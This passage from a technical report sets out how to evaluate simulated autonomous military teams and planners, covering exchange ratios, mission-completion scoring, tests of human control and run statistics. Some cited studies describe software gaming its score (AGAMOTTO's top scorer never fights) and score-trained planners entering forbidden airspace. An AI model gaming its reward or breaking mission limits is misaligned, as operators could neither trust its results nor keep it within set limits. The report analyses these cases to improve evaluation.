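With equal weapons, however, Clark and colleagues' fitted formula requires about 1.65 defenders per attacker, while the square law requires only slightly more than one. When the defenders' weapon range fell below a threshold, the attackers became equivalent to a swarm 10 to 100 times as large. These figures apply to one set of movement rules, and each result is an average over only five starting arrangements. They describe the scaling laws as properties of the model, which still need checking against real hardware.

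*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) describes another approach, which gives each drone its own probability of survival, based on how far away each opponent is and how likely that opponent is to still be flying. This is much more realistic than treating a swarm as one number. But the deterministic versions of this approach carry those probabilities forward as averages, which is the "averaging too soon" that Klopcic warns against.

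### Simulations that already contain the ratio

In some simulations, the exchange ratio is an input. The Dupuy Institute (2009) quotes a rule from a 1958 US Army manual that a force advancing with a 5 to 1 superiority in combat power takes about a fifth of the losses it inflicts. If a simulation uses this rule and the user rates a team's combat power at five times the opponent's, the team's loss exchange ratio will be about 5, which reflects only the rating the user entered.

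The Dupuy Institute also quotes a 1992 RAND version, in which both sides lose the same fraction of their forces when the attacker has three times the defender's force and the defender has prepared positions in mixed terrain. This fixes the fractional exchange ratio at 1, so the attacker loses three units for every one the defender loses. Before trusting an exchange ratio, evaluators should find out whether the simulator calculates losses from individual shots or looks them up from the force ratio, because a look-up can't show whether an autonomous team's decisions were any good.

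### Zero losses and misleading averages

If a team has no losses, its loss exchange ratio is undefined because the denominator is zero. Leaving such runs out discards the team's best results. Another common fix is to add one to the denominator, but this gives 10 casualties and no losses a ratio of 10, the same as the ordinary formula gives 10 casualties and one loss. It also cuts the ratio for 10 casualties and one loss from 10 to 5. The distortion is largest when losses are few.

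The Naval Postgraduate School team ran into this problem with a different ratio, the number of artillery rounds fired per enemy killed by artillery. Every set of 500 runs included at least one run with no artillery kills, so the team added one to the number of kills in each run. In an urban scenario, the adjusted ratios for three forces averaged between about 10 and 13 rounds per kill. When the team instead divided total rounds by total kills, all three figures were above 25. Readers who saw only the adjusted averages would think the artillery was more than twice as efficient as it was.

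Averaging ratios is misleading even when no run has zero losses. Suppose a team inflicts 10 casualties for 1 loss in one run and 2 casualties for 4 losses in another.

| Method | Adversary casualties per friendly loss | Friendly losses per adversary casualty |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two runs' ratios | (10 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 5.25 | (0.1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.05 |
| Ratio of the totals | 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 | 5 ÷ 12 = 0.42 |

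The team looks far ahead when the ratios are averaged (5.25), but slightly behind when the same ratios are inverted before averaging. The ratio of the totals doesn't have this problem, since inverting 2.4 gives 1 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.42. Slavík and Švígler show that the methods differ because the ratio of totals is a weighted average of the separate ratios, with each weighted by its share of friendly losses. The run with 4 losses therefore counts four times as much as the run with one.

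The ratio of totals is usually the better summary, but evaluators should calculate it separately for each scenario, or the scenario with the most casualties will dominate the result. The ratio also doesn't show how much runs vary, so evaluators should report it with a confidence interval and the number of runs that had no friendly losses.

### Exchange ratios in two studies

The Naval Postgraduate School study compared three mixes of tanks, infantry, artillery, helicopters and drones. The team ran each mix 500 times in each of three scenarios. These are the average force exchange ratios, based on surviving shares:

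| Scenario | Force A | Force B | Force C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain attack | 1.47 | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Urban clearance | 1.11 | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| Desert ambush | 4.33 | 6.18 | 5.02 |

The ratio depends more on the scenario than on the choice of force. Force A, the weakest of the three, has a far higher ratio in the desert than the best force has in the mountains. The best force also depends on the scenario. It is C in the mountains and B in the desert, while in the town B and C are too close to separate.

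The desert figures partly reflect the end conditions. In the mountain and urban scenarios, a run stops when the enemy falls to half strength, so even a force with no losses can't score much above 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. In the desert, the enemy fights until time runs out, so the ratio can go far higher. It is therefore reasonable to compare forces within a row, but differences between rows are weak evidence of which mission suits a force.

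MacAllister, Rupp and colleagues (2021), in *Using Machine Learning for Battle Management Analysis*, tested whether exchange ratios are associated with winning. They simulated 4,000 air defence missions with random numbers of aircraft and weapons, and calculated about 430 measures for each. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to tell wins from losses. The force ratio was the most important measure, with a score of 0.115, followed by the loss exchange ratio with 0.085 and a third measure with only 0.022. The model classified 85 percent of missions correctly.

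This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, since the defending side won 69 percent of the missions and always predicting a win would have been right that often. A version of the model given only each side's aircraft and weapons before the fight was right 84 percent of the time. Adding the data recorded during the missions, including the loss exchange ratio, raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The exchange ratio was correlated with winning, but probably in large part because both depended on which side had more aircraft.

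### Choosing between a ratio and the raw counts

A ratio is most informative when evaluators compare an autonomous team with a baseline in the same scenario, with the same opponent, starting numbers and end conditions. Losses on both sides must also be high enough that one more or one fewer hardly changes the ratio, and wearing down the adversary must be part of the mission. The fractional exchange ratio is the better choice when evaluators want to know which side would run out of units first, or when the two forces cost the same but differ in size.

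Raw counts are better than an exchange ratio when losses are rare, when the mission doesn't call for casualties, or when people are among the losses. A single ratio would mix soldiers with drones, so evaluators should calculate it for machines alone and report human losses separately.

If the mission requires putting every opponent out of action, and the team does so in every run, the number of adversary casualties is fixed. The exchange ratio then gives no information beyond the friendly loss count, which is easier to understand.

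Ratios also leave out the scale of the fighting. Suppose two teams each keep a crossing open for a convoy. One loses a single machine and puts one opponent out of action, for a ratio of 1. The other loses 15 machines and puts 30 opponents out of action, for a ratio of 2. The second team has the better ratio, but a commander who only needed the crossing open would prefer the first.

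## Scoring mission completion alongside losses

Exchange ratios don't measure whether the team did what it was sent to do, so evaluators need to score mission completion separately. A mission is complete when the team accomplishes its task within set limits, which usually cover time, civilian harm, the use of force and human control. A team that keeps a river crossing open until dusk has not completed its mission if it fired into a forbidden area or ignored an order to stop.

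Friendly losses can also be one of the limits on a mission. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) tests planning software for simulated air strikes. A mission breaks the paper's limits if fewer than 90 percent of the crewed aircraft survive, if a survivor returns with less than 15 percent of its fuel, or if a crewed aircraft enters closed airspace. Each mission has only four or six crewed aircraft, so losing one breaks the survival limit.

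None of those limits covers civilian harm, which is harder to set a number for. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes measures of civilian harm for comparing language models that plan military operations, but warns that the figures don't predict real casualties. Half of the 30 available actions were kinetic, which may have made the models more aggressive. A limit such as "no more harm than the crewed baseline causes in the same simulation" is therefore easier to defend than a fixed number of civilians harmed.

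### Yes-or-no, graded and staged scores

Evaluators can score completion as yes or no, as a matter of degree, or in a few stages. This table applies one version of each to an invented team that has to keep a crossing open until dusk.

| Outcome | Yes or no | Graded: share of the time the crossing was open | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open until dusk, within all limits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opponents take the crossing just before dusk | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
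| The team finds a sensor fault and withdraws safely | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Open until dusk, but the team fired where it was forbidden to | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Developers learn the most about a near miss from the graded score, but the team that broke the rules gets full marks under it. Evaluators who use a graded score have to apply the limits separately.

A yes-or-no score doesn't show how a team won or lost. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a StarCraft II test in which five units can win either by reaching a beacon or by destroying their opponents. It records four outcomes: a navigation win, a combat win, a combat loss and a timeout. Three learning methods seldom won by combat, even with five units against three, and most of their failures were timeouts. A win rate alone would show neither fact. The score used in training deducts 15 points for a timeout and 10 for losing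 every unit, plus separate deductions for the losses. Depending on the size of those deductions, a team that survives but runs out of time could score worse than one that is wiped out.

Graded scores work better when evaluators keep the parts separate. *HLSMAC* (2025), another StarCraft II test, uses different measures for each scenario, including how directly units move towards the target, how much damage they do to it and what share of them survives. Measuring movement towards a target is useful for diagnosis, but it is a poor substitute for measuring completion.

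*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a simulation in which the highest-scoring version of the software never completed its mission. Its squad had to destroy an enemy squad, each with about ten soldiers. The software earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, 0.45 for each enemy killed, and 0.002 for each decision that brought its squad closer to the enemy. It lost 0.5 for each friendly death. The version with the highest average score, 8.66, killed nobody and lost nobody.

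Corbett thinks the software settled too early on a mediocre solution, but the scoring may also have encouraged that solution. A run can last 5,000 steps. If the squad makes one decision per step and always moves closer, it can earn 10 points without firing. Destroying all ten enemies earns 9.5, plus any points gained on the way, and ends the run. In another version, the squad averaged one kill and half a loss per run and scored 2.04. That score isn't comparable with 8.66, because Corbett had removed the points for individual kills and losses.

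### When stopping is the right result

The SAIL-ON scoring scheme described earlier gives 1 for destroying the target without losses, 0.5 for giving up without losses and 0 for failure. If the aircraft has probability *q* of succeeding without loss, continuing earns *q* on average, so it scores better than giving up only when *q* is above 0.5.

Suppose the launchers' range has increased and the chance of success has dropped to 20 percent. Under a yes-or-no score, attacking scores 0.2 on average and stopping scores zero, so the software learns to attack. The staged score gives credit for stopping, which makes stopping the better choice. Evaluators can set that credit to match the stakes. With people aboard, a 50 percent chance of success is far too low to justify attacking, and a credit of 0.9 would make the software stop unless its chance of success was above 90 percent.

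The scheme in Chadwick and colleagues also has no entry for an aircraft that destroys the target but doesn't survive. Evaluators need to assign a score to every possible combination of task outcome and loss before the first run.

Giving credit for stopping can also reward a team that never attempts the mission. In the study by Bagci and colleagues, always standing down scored 0.340, while a rule that flew almost straight at the target scored 0.289 and broke a limit in 80 percent of missions. But standing down was often unnecessary. In two of the five scenarios, at least one plan destroyed much of the target and broke no limits in 200 test missions, yet software trained to respect the limits didn't commit to an attack in 23 of 30 cases in those scenarios.

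Bagci and colleagues distinguish cases where no acceptable plan exists from cases where the software hasn't found one yet. Evaluators can often tell which applies by replaying the run from the moment the team stopped and trying other actions. They should then report justified and unjustified stops separately.

Stopping a mission late can also be dangerous. None of the 14,567 test missions in which the aircraft stayed on the ground broke a limit, but 386 (23 percent) of the 1,695 that launched but never committed to the attack did.

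### Measuring human control

If human control is one of the mission's limits, evaluators have to test it. The most direct way is to plant faults, such as a false sensor reading or a machine that leaves its area, without telling the operators when to expect them.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Do operators notice the fault? | Share of planted faults they report, and how often they report faults that don't exist |
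| Do they intervene in time? | Share of faults they act on before harm occurs, and how many seconds were left |
| Can they stop the team? | Time from the order until the last machine stops, and how many machines never stop |

Human control works only if all of these steps succeed. If operators notice 90 percent of faults and act in time on 80 percent of those, and the whole team obeys 95 percent of the time, control works for only 68 percent of faults. Reporting only the 95 percent figure would make control look much better than it is.

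Wojton and colleagues list intervention, trust, workload and monitoring of teammates' dependability among the things to measure. They prefer quantitative and, where possible, objective measures, so logged times are better than asking operators whether they felt in control. Trust is also hard to interpret by itself, because high trust saves effort when the team is reliable but may stop the operator from checking a faulty one.

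The test should use real people as supervisors, because a simulated supervisor's reaction time is just a number somebody entered. The supervisors should oversee as many machines as they would in service, and for as long, including the uneventful hours when attention drifts. Evaluators should also test the stop order under jamming, when it may not reach every machine. They should count unnecessary interventions too, since an operator who stops the team at every odd reading will catch every fault but complete few missions.

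### COA-GPT's scores

In 2024, Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT, a language-model planner, on Operation TigerClaw using a single score that combined progress and losses. The planner gained 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each opposing unit it put out of action. It lost 10 points for each unit that retreated over a bridge and each friendly unit lost.

Goecks and Waytowich compared the planner with a human expert and four AI players, whose results came from earlier work by Waytowich and colleagues. Two of the AI players had learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, one from images of the battle and one from a list of unit positions. The other two used the same kinds of input but trained backwards from the end of a human's battle. The human expert played 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

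The planner was tested in two versions, one text-only and one that also received an image, each with zero, one and two human comments. Without comments, the text-only version had a higher average score than all four earlier AI players, and the image version roughly equalled them. Comments raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version averaged 3.4 percent less than the human expert, whose scores varied more.

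The human expert lost the fewest friendly units and put the most opponents out of action. Every version of the planner, even after human comments, lost more friendly units on average than the earlier AI players and put about as many opponents out of action. The planner's higher score must therefore have come mainly from getting units across bridges. That is progress in this mission, but a reader who saw only the total score might assume that the planner fought better.

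The planner produced a plan in seconds, while the best earlier AI player needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. For a commander with an hour to plan, that speed could matter more than a few extra points.

### How a total hides a trade

Two very different battles can have the same score under these rules:

| | Battle A | Battle B |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing units put out of action | 10 | 6 |
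| Friendly units lost | 8 | 2 |
| Bridge crossings, with no retreats | 8 | 6 |
| Score | 100 + 80 − 80 = 100 | 60 + 60 − 20 = 100 |
| Friendly units left, of 16 | 8 | 14 |
| Opposing units left, of 17 | 7 | 11 |

In Battle A, the friendly side loses six more units than in Battle B, but it inflicts four more losses and makes two more crossings. The two battles score the same when each friendly loss subtracts 10 points, a weight that the mission does not determine. If each loss subtracted 11 points, Battle B would score higher, 98 to 92. At 9 points, Battle A would score higher, 108 to 102.

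Later planners haven't solved this problem, but some related work makes it easier to see. Bagci and colleagues criticise COA-GPT for producing plans without testing how likely they are to break a limit, and they measure that probability for their own software. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, 2026) describes a small benchmark that gives each plan an artificial quality score. Vidra found that the benchmark stored the scenario description but didn't use it when generating plans, and fixed the fault. Evaluators can catch such errors by changing the mission and checking whether the plans change too.

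### Weights, limits and undominated options

The most common way to combine measures is to give each one a weight. In *Multi-UAV Mission Efficiency*, experts compared the criteria in pairs and described in words how much more important one was than the other. A standard method then turned their answers into weights. For example, if completion matters three times as much as friendly losses, and friendly losses matter twice as much as fuel, the weights are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, or about 67, 22 and 11 percent. The researchers tested how sensitive the results were to small changes, but hadn't yet asked the experts whether they agreed with the scores.

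Weights make the evaluators' priorities visible. Their main weakness is that a good result on one measure can offset a terrible result on another. Bagci and colleagues give a weight of 0.40 to the share of the target destroyed and 0.35 to the share of crewed aircraft that survive. Losing one of four crewed aircraft therefore lowers the score by 0.0875 points. Destroying another 22 percent of the target would offset that loss, a trade few commanders would accept if asked directly.

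A high weighted score can also hide failures that the score doesn't count. The software trained on the score alone got the highest score of all, 0.686, even though it entered closed airspace, which wasn't part of the score, in 1,000 of 3,000 test missions. It lost crewed aircraft in another 325.

The second approach is to apply hard limits first and compare scores only among the options that pass. It is better for civilian harm, the rules on force and human control, where no amount of success should excuse a violation. The limits need to hold in every scenario, because the average can be acceptable even when the result in one scenario is not. In the same study, one trained planner broke a limit in 3.4 percent of its missions overall, below the permitted 5 percent, but in 17 percent of its missions in one scenario.

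Hard limits don't have to lower scores much. When the paper's limit-aware software found an effective plan, it scored 0.690, against 0.692 for the unrestricted software in the same cases. Its overall score was lower mostly because it declined to attempt some missions.

The third approach shows every option that no other option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This table compares six of the study's options by this test, using the score and the share of missions that broke a limit.

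| Option | Score | Broke a limit | Did not commit to attack | Beaten by another option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software trained on the score alone | 0.686 | 44.2% | 0% | No |
| Software penalised for breaking limits | 0.581 | 0.4% | 27% | No |
| Software restricted to plans that a risk model accepts | 0.574 | 0.5% | 26% | Yes, narrowly |
| Fixed cautious rule | 0.488 | 31.3% | 0.4% | Yes |
| Fixed direct-attack rule | 0.289 | 80.2% | 5% | Yes |
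| Always stand down | 0.340 | 0% | 100% | No |

This approach needs no weights, and it eliminates both fixed attack rules. It still leaves the officials to choose among three very different options, one of which does nothing. Adding hard limits would remove the first row, and adding a minimum mission completion rate would remove the last.

The test is also too strict about tiny differences, since the gap between 0.581 and 0.574 is much smaller than the variation between training runs. Bagci and colleagues also tried drawing plans at random from those the software might propose, instead of always taking its first choice. The penalised software then broke limits in 5.8 percent of missions and the restricted software in 0.6 percent, with nearly equal scores. A planning tool that offers commanders several alternatives would need to be tested with random draws like these.

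For most autonomous teams, it makes sense to apply the hard limits first, then show the undominated options that remain, and use weights only if the officials still can't choose. The report should keep the separate measures whichever method the evaluators use.

### Redundancy and shared failures

Completion scores often favour larger teams because more machines mean more chances for one to succeed. The formula used earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, gives a 0.978 chance that at least one of three vehicles succeeds, but it assumes that they fail independently. Even a modest shared cause of failure makes that figure unreliable.

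Suppose that in a share *c* of missions, something stops every vehicle at once, such as jamming or a flaw in their common software. In the other missions, each vehicle succeeds independently with probability *r*. The team's chance of success is then:

(1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*)

To keep the comparison fair, each vehicle still has an overall chance of 0.72, so *r* = 0.72 ÷ (1 − *c*).

| Missions in which a shared cause stops every vehicle | One vehicle | Three vehicles | Ten vehicles |
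|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.978 | Over 0.999 |
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.937 | 0.950 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| 28% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Tests of single vehicles can't distinguish these rows, because a single vehicle succeeds equally often in all of them. The chance of success can't exceed 1 − *c*, however many vehicles the army buys. If shared failures affect 10 percent of missions, going from three vehicles to ten raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point and puts seven more vehicles at risk.

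*Collaborative Threat-Aware Autonomy (CTAA)* reports 100 simulated trials with varied patrols, in which a single vehicle succeeded 66 percent of the time and a three-vehicle team succeeded every time. Given the single-vehicle rate, the formula predicts only 96 percent for a team of three. One likely reason for the difference is that a patrol busy with one vehicle can't chase another, so one vehicle's failure can help the others. In a separate run where patrols pursued the nearest vehicle, they captured two of the three vehicles and the third got through.

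These trials are good evidence that vehicles can help each other in this way, but they didn't test shared failures. They varied the patrols' range, position and speed, and didn't include jamming or software faults. They also counted the mission as a success if any vehicle arrived. If only one of the three carries what the mission needs, a decoy's arrival doesn't complete the mission and the formula doesn't apply. To test shared failures, evaluators should disable something that all the machines depend on and count how many missions still succeed.

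### The body count in Vietnam

The American war in Vietnam is the standard warning against making casualties the goal. American commanders relied heavily on the number of enemy dead because the war had no stable front line by which to judge progress, and their strategy was to kill enemy fighters faster than the other side could replace them. Officers knew their superiors wanted high counts, which gave them a reason to exaggerate and to record dead civilians as fighters.

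In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, a US division reported 10,899 enemy dead and fewer than 300 of its own, a ratio of more than 35 to 1. But the division captured only 748 weapons, and the Army's inspector general later concluded that civilian casualties may have numbered between 5,000 and 7,000. For *The War Managers* (1977), the former general Douglas Kinnard surveyed generals who had served in Vietnam. Only 2 percent called the body count a valid measure of progress.

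A simulator prevents the false reporting, but software that earns points for every adversary casualty still has a reason to look for fights.

The case for counting adversary casualties is still strong. Some missions do aim to defeat a force, and Corbett's squad shows how a high score can hide the fact that nobody tried to. In other missions, a high count can reveal unnecessary killing. The number of opponents still able to fight also affects whether the crossing will be safe the next day.

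The mistake in Vietnam was to treat more enemy deaths as always better. Evaluators can avoid it by giving credit for adversary casualties only when the task requires them, and only up to the number required. If stopping half of a convoy achieves the purpose, stopping the rest should earn no further credit.

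## Repeating runs and stating the uncertainty

Completion rates, loss counts and exchange ratios come from a limited number of runs, and a second set of runs with the same team would give somewhat different figures. Evaluators need to know how much the figures would vary, or they may credit a team with an advantage that was due to chance.

### Why runs differ

| Source of variation | Example | What evaluators must repeat to sample it |
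|---|---|---|
| Weapon effects and sensing | The same shot hits in one run and misses in the next | The run, with new random numbers |
| The team's own choices | A planner writes two different plans from the same orders | The planning as well as the run |
| The opponent's choices | An opponent waits instead of advancing | The run, with an opponent whose choices vary |
| Training | Developers train the same software twice and get two different teams | The training, then the runs |

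A thousand runs of one plan against a scripted opponent sample only the variation in the first row of the table. That may be enough, depending on the claim. If the army will field one trained version of the software, evaluators can ignore the variation from training. If they want to claim that the training method produces good teams, or that next year's version will be as good, they need to test several trained versions.

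Software can also behave differently from run to run when its settings are supposed to prevent it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the same 500 programming tasks ten times in each of twelve configurations. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' randomness to zero didn't help, partly because the computers don't do the arithmetic exactly the same way each time. A military team that uses a language model to plan has the same cause of variation, though the size of the effect may differ.

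Small early differences can reverse the result. In *Study of an Ergodicity Pitfall in Multitrajectory Simulation*, Gilmer and Sullivan (2001) simulated a tiny battle in which a scouting unit meets a weak defender before the main force attacks. If the scouts do well, a stronger defender takes over the position, and the main attack goes worse. After 50 million runs, the losses still formed uneven clusters rather than a smooth bell curve.

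The modeller also partly decides how much simulated runs vary. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, found that the results of a combat model can change substantially depending on where the modeller adds chance and how much. The variation between simulated runs is therefore not a reliable guide to the variation between real missions.

### Choosing the number of runs

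Evaluators should start from the smallest difference that would change the decision. Suppose a crewed baseline completes 70 percent of its missions, and officials would switch to the autonomous team only if it completed at least 80 percent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses this approximation:

runs per team = 16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between the baseline and the team, evaluators need a number of runs for each equal to 16 times the squared standard deviation, divided by the square of the difference. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, the squared standard deviation is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for the baseline and 0.16 for the team, or 0.185 on average. Detecting a difference of 0.1 therefore takes 16 × 0.185 ÷ 0.1², or 296 runs for each.

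| Baseline completes | Team completes | Runs needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 60 |
| 70% | 80% | 296 |
| 70% | 75% | 1,272 |
| 70% | 71% | About 33,000 |

Military studies have often used far fewer runs. Deason (2004), in *Determining A Minimal Alternatives Replication Set For Constructive Combat Simulation*, reports that 11 to 21 runs per case were usual for CASTFOREM, a US Army combat simulation that had become very slow. By the same formula, 21 runs per case can reliably detect only a huge difference, such as 50 percent against 87 percent, so finding no difference in a study of that size is very weak evidence that none exists.

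For loss counts, evaluators have to estimate the standard deviation from pilot runs, and a small pilot gives a poor estimate. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) puts the uncertainty in that estimate at about 27 percent with eight runs. Because the formula for the number of runs squares the standard deviation, an estimate 27 percent too low gives only about half the runs needed. By the same calculation, 30 pilot runs reduce the uncertainty to about 13 percent.

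The Department of Defense recommends sequential testing, in which each round builds on earlier results. This saves runs, but evaluators need to set the stopping rule beforehand. If they check after every batch and stop as soon as the team is ahead, they will too often find an advantage that doesn't exist.

### Runs that are not independent

These formulas assume that every run is an independent sample. Goecks and Waytowich ran each version of COA-GPT 50 times, but those runs aren't independent because they repeat five plans ten times each. Most of the variation is between plans, so the 50 runs are closer to five measurements, each taken ten times.

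The size of the problem depends on *ρ*, the share of the total variance that lies between plans. With *R* runs per plan, treating all the runs as independent understates the variance of the average by this factor, called the design effect:

1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The standard error, which is the typical error of an average, grows with the square root of the design effect.

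| Share of variance between plans | Design effect | Effective sample from 50 runs | Standard error, compared with 50 independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 2.3 times |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 3.0 times |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 3.2 times |

COA-GPT is probably near the bottom of this table. Goecks and Waytowich reported the standard deviation over the 50 runs, which describes the spread fairly, but dividing it by √50 gives a standard error about a third of the right size. Five plans are also probably too few to show whether the small gap between the best version and the human expert is real. Since the planner generates a plan in seconds, 50 plans with one run each would have taken about the same simulation time and given much better evidence.

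Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same problem in 16 language models that each attempted 99 programming tasks five times. Treating all 495 results for a model as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new tasks, and about twice as wide as it should have been for a claim about those 99 tasks only. Evaluators of a military team likewise have to say whether their interval applies to the 20 scenarios they ran or to all scenarios of that kind.

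Repeats couldn't do much for the wider claim. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by 14 percent for the typical model and 23 percent at most, because the models usually passed a problem every time or failed it every time. A combat simulation with more chance in it would gain more. Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of repeats:

*R* = √((variance within scenarios ÷ variance between scenarios) × (cost of a new scenario ÷ cost of a run))

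If the variance between scenarios equals the variance between repeats of the same scenario, and creating a new scenario takes as many resources as 100 runs, ten repeats per scenario is best. If creating scenarios or plans takes few resources, evaluators should use the budget for more of them, and repeat each two or three times to measure how much the repeats vary.

### Intervals for rates and ratios

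A 95 percent interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 evaluations. For completion rates, the Wilson interval is a good default. If a team completes 40 of 50 independent missions, the rate is 80 percent and the Wilson interval is 67 to 89 percent. If the 50 runs are only five distinct plans repeated almost identically, the effective sample size is five and the interval widens to 38 to 96 percent.

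The usual textbook formula, which assumes a bell curve, is worse for small samples. If a team completes all 20 of its missions, that formula gives an interval of 100 to 100 percent, while the Wilson formula gives 84 to 100 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against bell-curve methods when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, because these methods usually greatly understate the uncertainty.

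The uncertainty in an exchange ratio has no simple formula, so evaluators can estimate it with a bootstrap. They draw plans at random from those they tested, with repeats allowed, until they have the same number they started with, and calculate the ratio of total adversary casualties to total friendly losses. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the ratios. If the evaluation covers many scenarios instead of many plans, they draw whole scenarios.

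Suppose each of five plans loses 5 friendly machines in every run, and the plans put 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 adversary machines out of action per run, respectively. Ten runs of each plan give 300 adversary losses and 250 friendly losses, a loss exchange ratio of 1.2.

| Method | 95 percent interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap over the 50 runs, ignoring plans | 1.04 to 1.36 |
| Bootstrap over the five plans | 0.72 to 1.68 |
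| Five plan averages, with a *t*-based interval | 0.41 to 1.99 |

The first method is wrong, and it is the only one that puts the planner clearly ahead of its opponent. The second is much better, but its interval is still too narrow because it bootstraps over only five plans. The third averages the runs within each plan and treats those averages as the sample, which is how *SpatialBench* (2025) handles repeated runs of the same task. It then uses the *t*-distribution, which widens the interval to allow for the small number of plans. This method works here because friendly losses are the same for every plan. When they vary, the best remedy is more plans.

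An evaluation with many measures will also produce false alarms. If an evaluator compares two equally good teams on 20 independent measures, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one 95 percent interval will show a difference between them. The software described in *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison made, including those the evaluator might prefer not to report.

### Matched seeds

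A seed is the number that starts a simulator's sequence of random numbers. If evaluators run two teams with the same seed, both can face the same weather, the same opponent positions and the same luck, so more of the remaining difference comes from the teams. This invented example counts the machines each team lost with eight seeds:

| Seed | Baseline losses | Autonomous team losses | Difference |
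|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.25 | 1.25 |

If evaluators ignore the matching, the 95 percent interval for the average saving is −1.2 to 3.7 machines, so the team might be worse than the baseline. If they calculate the interval from the paired differences in the last column, the same runs give 0.7 to 1.8. The second interval is narrower because pairing removes the variation between easy and hard seeds. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences with their standard errors whenever an evaluation compares several systems.

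Matching can fail without anyone noticing. If one team moves differently, the simulator may use its eleventh random number to decide a hit in one run and a sensor detection in the other. After that, chance events no longer match between the two runs. Giving the weather, the opponent and each unit separate sequences of random numbers helps prevent this. If the matching fails, the paired interval is still valid, but it will be little or no narrower than an unpaired one.

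Deason proposed saving time by running fewer random seeds. Analysts would run the baseline with 21 seeds, find the seven with results closest to the median, and run each alternative with only those. In an example with a defending infantry battalion, the seven seeds led to the same conclusions as all 21. But the differences in that example were large, and choosing the middle seeds leaves out those where the baseline did unusually badly. Deason offered the method as a first pass to show where more runs are worthwhile, and it shouldn't be used for anything more.

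### Rare, grave events

Some events, such as an attack on people who have surrendered, matter even if they happen only once in a thousand missions. Suppose no such event occurs in 300 independent runs. If the true rate were *r*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 1 percent, so the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 1 percent. At that rate, an army that sent such teams on 1,000 missions a year could expect about ten of these events a year.

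Dividing 3 by the number of runs quickly gives the same limit. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without an event, and ruling out a rate above one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. The runs have to be independent here too. If the 300 runs were ten repeats of each of 30 scenarios, and the scenario alone determined whether the event happened, the limit would be nearly 10 percent.

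Random runs are therefore an inefficient way to find rare failures, and evaluators should also search for them deliberately. The Department of Defense describes failure path testing, in which testers create conditions such as invalid inputs, lost network connections and software crashes, then check whether the system recovers safely. A single failure found this way proves that the failure is possible and gives developers something to fix.

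Because testers choose the conditions, a search doesn't give an overall failure rate, but evaluators can use its results to estimate how much one weakness adds to that rate. Suppose a search finds that a team often fires in a forbidden area when fog and heavy jamming coincide. Evaluators can then run random missions within those conditions. If the team fails in 8 percent of them, and users expect those conditions in one mission out of 200, the weakness adds about 0.04 percentage points to the overall failure rate. This estimate is only as accurate as the one-in-200 figure, and it leaves out failures in other conditions.

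Favouring likely events also distorts rates. Gilmer and Sullivan tried to save computing time by splitting simulations into branches at random events and preferentially continuing the more probable branches. In their smallest scenario, this produced a different distribution of losses from the ordinary runs, and using more than about 10,000 branches did not reduce the difference.

### When the average hides a disaster

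Armstrong (2005), in *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat*, calculated the outcome of one exchange between two identical groups of six ships. On average, 0.88 ships survive on each side, but few of the likely outcomes are close to that average. Each side has a 54 percent chance of having no survivors, and when it does have some, the average is 1.91. The 90 percent range is 0 to 3.67.

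An average can also favour the wrong team. In this invented example, two teams of 20 machines each complete 100 runs. Team A loses 2 machines in every run. Team B loses 1 machine in each of 95 runs and all 20 in each of the other five, so its average loss is slightly lower, at 1.95 machines per run.

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses | 2 | 1.95 |
| Median losses | 2 | 1 |
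| Runs that lose more than half the team | 0% | 5% |
| Average losses in the worst 5% of runs | 2 | 20 |

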